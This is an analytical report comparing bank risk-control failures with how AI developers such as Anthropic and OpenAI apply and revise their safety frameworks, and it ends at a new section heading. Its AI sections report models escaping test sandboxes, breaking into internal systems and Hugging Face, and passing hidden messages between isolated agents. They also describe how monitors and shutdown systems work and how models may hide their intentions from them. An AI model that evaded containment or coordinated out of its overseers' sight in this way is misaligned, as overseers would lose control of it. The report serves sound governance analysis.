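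The supervisors thought pay might have encouraged too much risk-taking, but they did not test whether firms with better pay schemes lost less. They wrote more about internal charges, which reduce a desk's profit before the bank calculates bonuses. Suppose a desk would earn $15 million for promising a $1 billion loan that it expects to sell to investors. If the bank charges the desk $10 million for the cash the loan might tie up, the desk keeps $5 million and may decide the deal isn't worth it. Unlike a limit, a charge can discourage a trade long before any breach. But the bank has to set the charge correctly, and several firms that got into trouble had charged too little for this risk or nothing at all.

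Automatic consequences look most promising because the other features still depend on someone being willing to refuse. But the evidence rests mainly on judgments about what might have happened at a few failed banks, and a business that dislikes an automatic rule can still press managers to remove it.

### When supervisors had the warnings

Outside supervisors should find it easier to refuse, since they have legal powers over the bank and no client to lose. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, received JPMorgan's reports of the CIO's breaches but did not act on them. Its head, Thomas Curry, later admitted there were "red flags we failed to notice and act upon", according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. The day after JPMorgan announced its loss, the official in charge of supervising large banks told Curry it was an "embarrassment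 issue". The OCC seems to have trusted JPMorgan's reputation for managing risk more than the bank's own reports.

The Federal Reserve issued 54 written supervisory findings to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open when the bank failed in March 2023, not counting consumer issues. Each finding is called a matter requiring attention (MRA), or a matter requiring immediate attention if it is more urgent. It tells a bank to fix a weakness but is not a legal order.

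| Subject of the finding | Open when SVB failed |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Capital and lending | 3 |
| The board, internal audit and the risk management programme | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk model | 1 |
| Trust and fiduciary services | 1 |

Nearly half the findings had little to do with SVB's failure. The only one specifically about interest-rate risk dates from November 2022, seven months after the bank had exceeded its own limit and changed its deposit assumptions. The liquidity findings, from November 2021, were more relevant. They covered the bank's stress tests, limits and plan for a cash shortage. But SVB could work on all of these for more than a year without selling or hedging its bonds, so the findings largely fit the definition of compliance theatre for the risk that mattered most.

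Supervisors were slow to take stronger action. They had rated every part of the bank satisfactory or better each year from 2017 to 2021. In autumn 2021 a new team considered a low rating for governance, but decided it didn't yet have enough support because its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The team issued the low rating in August 2022. That should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to fix its problems. Supervisors were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

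The team did understand some of the danger by then. On 1 December 2022 it warned senior colleagues that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year, and that SVB might have to sell bonds at a loss if the outflows continued.

Supervision staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. No written policy required this, and the reviewers found it hard to judge how much the pressure had mattered. Staffing was another likely cause, as the banking industry's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the number of Federal Reserve supervision staff fell by 3%.

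### Fines and personal liability

The PRA had also identified part of the problem at Credit Suisse before Archegos defaulted. In 2019 it told the bank it was concerned about how the UK subsidiaries managed risks that staff elsewhere had taken on. In 2020 it acknowledged some progress but said significant work remained. The bank's own auditors later found that, of the improvements prompted by an earlier problem, staff had marked some as complete too soon and others didn't work well. One example was the Counterparty Oversight Committee, whose members did not fully understand their role.

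In July 2023 the PRA fined the two UK subsidiaries £87.1 million ($119 million), after a 30% discount for settling early. That was about 2% of the $5.1 billion the subsidiaries had lost on Archegos. The prospect of such a fine was unlikely to make the bank more careful when the prospect of losing billions had not. UBS had completed its takeover of Credit Suisse the month before, so UBS's shareholders bore the cost, and the people who had approved the exceptions paid nothing towards it.

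The UK tries to fix this by holding senior managers personally accountable. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must name the executive responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. This could make managers less willing to approve risky clients.

But the regime applied throughout the Archegos episode, and Credit Suisse had allocated responsibility for the swaps as the regime required. The bank oversaw them through a service agreement modelled on a standard internal document, and in practice information about the risks did not reach the right people in the UK. The PRA's notice contains findings only against the subsidiaries, so it does not show how far the regime can punish individuals in such a case.

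Personal liability may also encourage managers to protect themselves with records, as Power's work on risk management predicts, because they may have to prove that they took "reasonable steps". The rule would be harder to satisfy with paperwork if managers were liable when an exposure stayed above its limit beyond a fixed date. But they might then refuse sensible exceptions too.

### The shift towards material financial risk

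Banks have long complained that American examiners pay too much attention to policies and documents. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine describes complaints about inconsistent findings, a growing number of "matters requiring attention" (MRAs), and demands with no clear connection to financial risk or a breach of the law. If examiners do reward good paperwork, a bank can satisfy them by improving its procedures without reducing its risk.

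In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a rule to change this. They issued the final version, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), in August 2026. It takes effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains.

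The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is one of the main legal grounds for action against a bank. Some courts had relied on a 1966 definition that covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new definition still requires imprudent conduct, but the conduct must also have caused material financial harm to the bank, be likely to cause such harm, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

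The agencies proposed a somewhat looser test for MRAs. Examiners could issue one if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause such harm under foreseeable conditions, or if the bank had broken a banking law. They could still make suggestions about other weaknesses but could not treat those suggestions as MRAs. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the final rule requires examiners to connect a finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, and a gap in a policy is not enough by itself. The FDIC is reviewing its older findings and will either reclassify them as MRAs or close them.

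Supporters argue that this will focus both examiners and banks on the risks that cause failures. One told the OCC and FDIC that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time responding to them. Clear definitions should also help banks appeal findings. Another supporter objected that examiners had used MRAs to make policy privately, one bank at a time, when agencies should make rules in public. The agencies agreed that boards and managers needed more freedom to make everyday decisions, and cited the bank failures of March 2023, including SVB's, as evidence that supervisors should focus on financial risk.

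Opponents reply that weak policies and controls can be early signs of a financial problem, and that supervisors who wait until serious harm is likely may be too late to prevent it. They also warned the OCC and FDIC that banks might improve their financial results by neglecting their controls, and that the rule overlooked dangers to the financial system as a whole. Some preferred a test based on "reasonably foreseeable" harm or on plausible stress conditions. The agencies answered that their experience did not support the claim about early signs, and that examiners could still comment on weak procedures and act if those weaknesses met the new tests.

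The word "likely" matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one practice has a 60% chance of costing a bank $500 million, and another has a 10% chance of wiping out its $10 billion of capital. The second has the larger expected loss, $1 billion compared with $300 million, but only the first is clearly likely to cause a loss. The agencies considered setting a minimum probability, with 10% and 51% as examples, but decided that nobody could measure the chances precisely enough. Examiners might still be able to act on the 10% risk if their superiors accept the argument that a bank with a one-in-ten chance of failing already presents a material risk to the insurance fund.

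SVB offers some support to both sides. Supporters of the new rule can point out that 15 findings concerned technology, data and suppliers, while only one concerned interest-rate risk. But SVB's supervisors lost time because they felt they needed more proof, and the new rule raises the standard of proof further. When they criticised the bank's liquidity planning in November 2021, interest rates were still very low and a run would have seemed unlikely. Under the new rule, they might have been able to issue those findings, but would have found it harder to justify a legal order.

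Société Générale is a harder case for both approaches. Kerviel's fictitious trades made his risk look small, so an examiner who needed evidence of likely financial harm would have found little in early 2007. An examiner who checked whether staff followed their procedures would have found that they nearly always did. To discover the fraud, either examiner would have had to check whether the trades behind the alerts existed.

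The effect of the new rule will also depend on how examiners use it. The American Action Forum, which sees the rule as a way to reduce examiner overreach and compliance costs, warns that the change may remain "largely theoretical" unless the culture of supervision changes too. The OCC didn't need a new definition to question JPMorgan in 2012, because the reports it received already showed that the CIO was exceeding its limits on financial risk.

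## How AI developers' safety rules have been applied and revised

Bank supervisors can legally restrict a bank's business, even if they are slow to do so. AI developers mostly supervise themselves. Each company writes its own safety framework, tests its own models and decides whether they pass. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

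AI developers revise their safety rules often, and Anthropic is on its ninth version. Some revisions correct mistakes and others make the rules easier to meet, so each time a rule changes, we need to know whether the risk changed too.

### From a capability to a safeguard

A safety framework ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests models for this during development and before release. If a model reaches High, the company must protect it against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which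 safeguards are needed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic structure and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, also lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI has to decide whether a set of test results amounts to "meaningful" help, which takes much more judgement than comparing a bank's risk reading with a numerical limit. The result also depends on how the test is run, much as a bank's reading depends on its VaR model. A model that solves a dangerous task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. A tester who allows only one attempt could therefore conclude that the model is below the threshold, even though an attacker who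 kept trying would eventually succeed.

### Who can approve, excuse and amend

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the main role to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. The company's board shares some powers with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors.

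| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Allow an exception | No general waiver, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the company reports departures from its stated safeguards, usually afterwards | The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
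| Amend the rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes |
| Publish | A risk report every three to six months, safety goals and each new version of the policy | Test results for its most advanced models |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who run the business make the final decision on a release. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Anthropic's board and Trust normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The Basel Committee wants a bank's risk staff to be more independent than this.

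Anthropic escalates one kind of decision to its board and the Trust. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. Credit Suisse had no such rule when it extended its temporary limit for Archegos.

Anthropic also promises an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Société Générale's staff would have done well in such a review in 2007. Separately, outside experts must examine the reasoning in an Anthropic risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request such an examination at any time.

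### Rules revised to fit the practice

In an October 2024 entry in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as allowing several attempts or step-by-step reasoning. Tests in one area were not designed to show that a model was still a safe distance from the threshold, a distance the policy defined as a sixfold increase in scale.

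Anthropic judged that all four departures from its policy posed minimal risk, and changed the policy to fit three of them. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the wording about replacing tests, and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. The fourth departure involved missing techniques, and Anthropic began tracking those gaps.

There were sensible reasons for this. A delay of three days hardly matters, and Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of improving the tests. Nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin reliably. But the missing techniques were the most serious lapse, because omitting them could make a model look safer than it was. The longer interval reduced that risk only if staff used the extra time to run better tests.

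The next change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic requires these protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and they include a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying the model. The standard had excluded only one kind of thief within the company, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

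Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, the main danger was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which security against theft would not prevent.

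The argument about theft holds only if theft by an insider is very unlikely, and Anthropic published no estimate of how likely it was. A single thief who posted the model online would give large numbers of people an unguarded copy, and Anthropic could not fix a stolen copy as it can fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic did not say that it had removed any protection, so the amendment probably did not change the risk from insiders. But if the company's security already met the old standard, Anthropic had little need to change the standard just before a release. If its security fell short, the amendment spared it from having to improve security or delay the model. JPMorgan's new VaR model similarly ended a limit breach without the bank having to sell positions. The rest of ASL-3 added real protection, including automated filters that block dangerous requests.

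### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules that lets it adjust its safeguards if rivals release high-risk AI. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, described the clause as a response to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for using it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

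The clause changed no safeguard by itself. The argument for it is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But it makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on its least careful competitor. The requirement to announce an adjustment does constrain OpenAI, because outsiders would at least know that it had made an exception. Lehman's directors, by contrast, learned of a breach only after more than four months.

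Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this promise with two lists: the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals, and the measures it thinks the whole industry needs, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic described a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

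The argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds three, for a total of four. If the careful developer pauses, its one point goes away, but the careless one may grow faster. The total rises if the careless developer's contribution reaches five points and falls if it reaches only three and a half. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect, and the company deciding whether to pause would lose revenue by pausing. Lehman gave up its limit on single deals partly because competitors could accept deals it had to refuse.

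In a qualified defence, GovAI's analysis argued that Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than leaving in place promises it would not keep. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, since dropping a promise the company would have broken anyway doesn't raise the risk, but it does show that the promise gave people less protection than they thought.

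Anthropic kept two commitments to delay development, both limited to models that can automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor at the frontier cannot make such an argument. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

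The February rewrite therefore had no immediate effect on risk, because Anthropic was not holding back a model under the old promise. Its later effect will depend on what the company does when a pause would be expensive.

### Moving a threshold

Those commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research, so which models they cover depends on how Anthropic defines that ability. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. That doubt led to more scrutiny in this case, as Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

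Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress also crosses the threshold if it reaches double its earlier pace, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally achieved a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would give them two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

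Anthropic added in July that a steady pace of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI tools doubled what researchers achieve while a shortage of chips halved it, progress would continue at its old rate. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect.

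That is a good reason if speed is the only concern. But one danger Anthropic associates with this threshold is that AI systems may do much of the research behind the company's safety assessments and could manipulate the evidence. This danger depends on how much of the work AI does, however fast the field is moving. A separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, covers part of it.

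The July version also reduced the number of people who see a complete risk report. Anthropic used to give one to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly edited version, so fewer employees can check whether an omission matters. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

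Anthropic is much more open about such changes than Lehman was. It publishes old versions of its policy and explains each amendment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on the thresholds the company had changed since the previous report.

The rewrite also introduced public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on. Some are easier to complete than to turn into safety improvements. For example, one goal was to write an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) recorded it as achieved once staff had sent the report to leadership, which does not show that anyone improved a safeguard.

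Another goal was more demanding because it depended on a test result that could have been disappointing. Anthropic aimed to build a method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters. Meeting this goal reduces the risk if staff then close the gaps the system finds.

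### Decisions that cost something

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the model but also lost the company sales. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the restriction, because the thresholds do not cover cyberattacks.

OpenAI introduced its restrictions after an accident in July 2026, when its models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. They also wrote files to the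 service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold.

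The company also began monitoring far more of its training and testing. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the run.

Société Générale usually closed an alert once Kerviel had given an explanation, whether or not anyone understood it. Under OpenAI's rule, work stops if staff remain unsure. But the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write as they work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed to research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's aims. The monitors also examine what models do, and OpenAI said it had designed its training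 to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

The new system faced a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. That was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed for an alert that staff could not clear.

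OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. The most useful repair was to the automatic response, which had failed even though the alarm worked.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes that repair. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop, and the models' output also stops if the central system fails. Credit Suisse had no such block when its traders renewed Archegos's swaps by mistake.

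OpenAI now also requires models to pass a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before release. It considers the move to staff use a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, the company says it will stop training or withhold the model.

Some of that evidence is supposed to come from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treated full safety cases as an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. These documents could easily become forms to complete. They will be a real control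 if a weak one stops a run, but it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. The assessors can give outsiders better information, which Lehman's regulator also had, but approving releases is not part of their job.

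Both pauses reduced risk while they lasted, and the stronger isolation, monitoring and shutdown system should reduce it for longer. But OpenAI acted mainly because its models had escaped, and it is less clear how much its written framework constrained the company. By 7 August, OpenAI had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 18 August, many Astra runs were still paused, but others were continuing under the company's strictest security rules.

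OpenAI could reply that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical, and that those security rules were the safeguards the framework called for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and required stronger safeguards for release. But OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt, and if that standard is easy to meet, development could resume without much reduction in risk.

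### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow the framework they publish. They may change it, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

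The law therefore makes it harder for a company to ignore a rule quietly, as Lehman did with its limit on single deals, but does much less to stop the company from openly loosening the rule first. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 change lawfully by publishing it with its reasons.

Companies can also write a separate document to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and went beyond legal requirements in places. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. If the legal document is less demanding, a company might comply with the law while breaking its other promises.

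METR (2025) wrote a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, which AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. The template could still help a developer meet its legal duties, although METR did not guarantee this. Krawiec made a similar point about corporate compliance programmes, whose visible parts are easy to copy.

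European regulators have more power over a model than Californian ones. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US federal government reviews advanced models before release, but the process is voluntary and the government had not published its details by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A developer can release a model in either place without an outsider's permission, but only the EU has a clear power to take it off the market.

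Even that power applies late. The models that escaped at OpenAI in July and September were still in testing or training, so there was no product to recall. The laws do cover some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to certain models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model might evade human oversight. But OpenAI's own staff carry out those assessments, and during an escape only they can stop the run.

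## Do AI safety teams face the same pressures?

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, describes the sequence. In May, employees noticed that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face.

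Société Générale's staff closed alerts about Kerviel in a similar way, by resolving each discrepancy without finding its cause. But a missed warning doesn't prove that anyone was under pressure. OpenAI's employees apparently did not understand what the messages meant, and the campaign's account does not mention a manager overruling them.

The comparison with bank risk staff is also loose because "AI safety team" covers several jobs. Some staff research alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Others test models for dangerous abilities or run the safeguards. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) observed that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, which is a bank risk officer's whole job.

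### Who can stop a release

Lehman's chief risk officer could object to a deal but couldn't block it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position because it only makes recommendations. But the Safety and Security Committee above it, which is part of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, can halt a release. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety decisions.

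The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for more data had delayed other models too. Credit Suisse's oversight committee never used its authority over Archegos so firmly. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not said when or why the committee asked for the delays.

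The committee also shares a weakness with the one at Credit Suisse, because its members depend on what staff tell them. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the board of the business.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety standards can change what it releases. It is weaker evidence that safety staff have power, because executives who are already worried don't need to be overruled.

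### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

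One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The table shows three possible readings, with OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 set at 100 units. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the company's total doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
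| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

If most of the computing power was due at the end, OpenAI could have given the team 2% for three years and still kept its promise. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share of the company's total would have fallen to 2.5% by the fourth year. Archegos's fixed margins shrank relative to its positions for the same reason. OpenAI later said it was keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could keep the promise without giving the team any more computing power.

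Personal influence also mattered. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his standing in the company. One source said the problems had begun earlier.

AI safety researchers need the same chips that the company uses to build its products, so their work competes with the business more directly than a bank's risk department does. OpenAI has recently devoted more resources to some kinds of safety. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power, and OpenAI says that stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it introduced these measures after its models had escaped, and they protect current models, whereas its Superalignment team was preparing for future ones.

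### Days to test a model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine a new model, o3, after allowing six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved said the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

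A short safety test can miss serious risks. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities two months into their work, long after a one-week test would have finished. It also recounts a claim that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests. Tests fit the definition of compliance theatre if the company has already decided to launch regardless of the results.

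A shorter test isn't always worse, because staff can automate many tests and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less new work. A six-month test would also be hard to fit between releases, which come about 110 days apart according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). But companies choose that pace and can slow down. Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

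### Shares, jobs and dissent

Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. People leaving the company had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company publicly. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it. Such a clause can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it.

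Shares give staff a reason to avoid delays even without such a clause. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. If a three-month delay to a model would lower the share price by 3%, a safety researcher with $4 million of shares would lose $120,000 by successfully arguing for it. A serious accident would also lower the share price, which gives the researcher some reason to prevent one, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

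AI safety staff speak out more openly than bank risk staff. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). It is hard to imagine a senior risk manager at Lehman doing the same. However, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also issued warnings, so an employee can agree that AI is dangerous without defying management. Opposing a particular release is a harder test of whether staff can speak freely.

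*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company explained in its reply what would happen to an employee who refused to approve a model.

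California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks when those staff report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power over them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not protect public posts like Coxon's.

Many people have left, some in protest and others without giving a public reason. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike resigned that May. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that OpenAI broke up another group, its mission alignment team, in February 2026. CTech lists the head of safety systems among the company's more recent departures. Resignations can draw attention to a problem, but they also leave fewer people inside who are likely to object next time.

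Interviews suggest quieter pressures too. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention when colleagues were focused on launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up their working relationships, and they took personal risks when they raised problems. The study concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. Staff at AI developers have voiced similar worries. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), a co-author of a government-commissioned report said the staff's level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

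### When a model suspects a test

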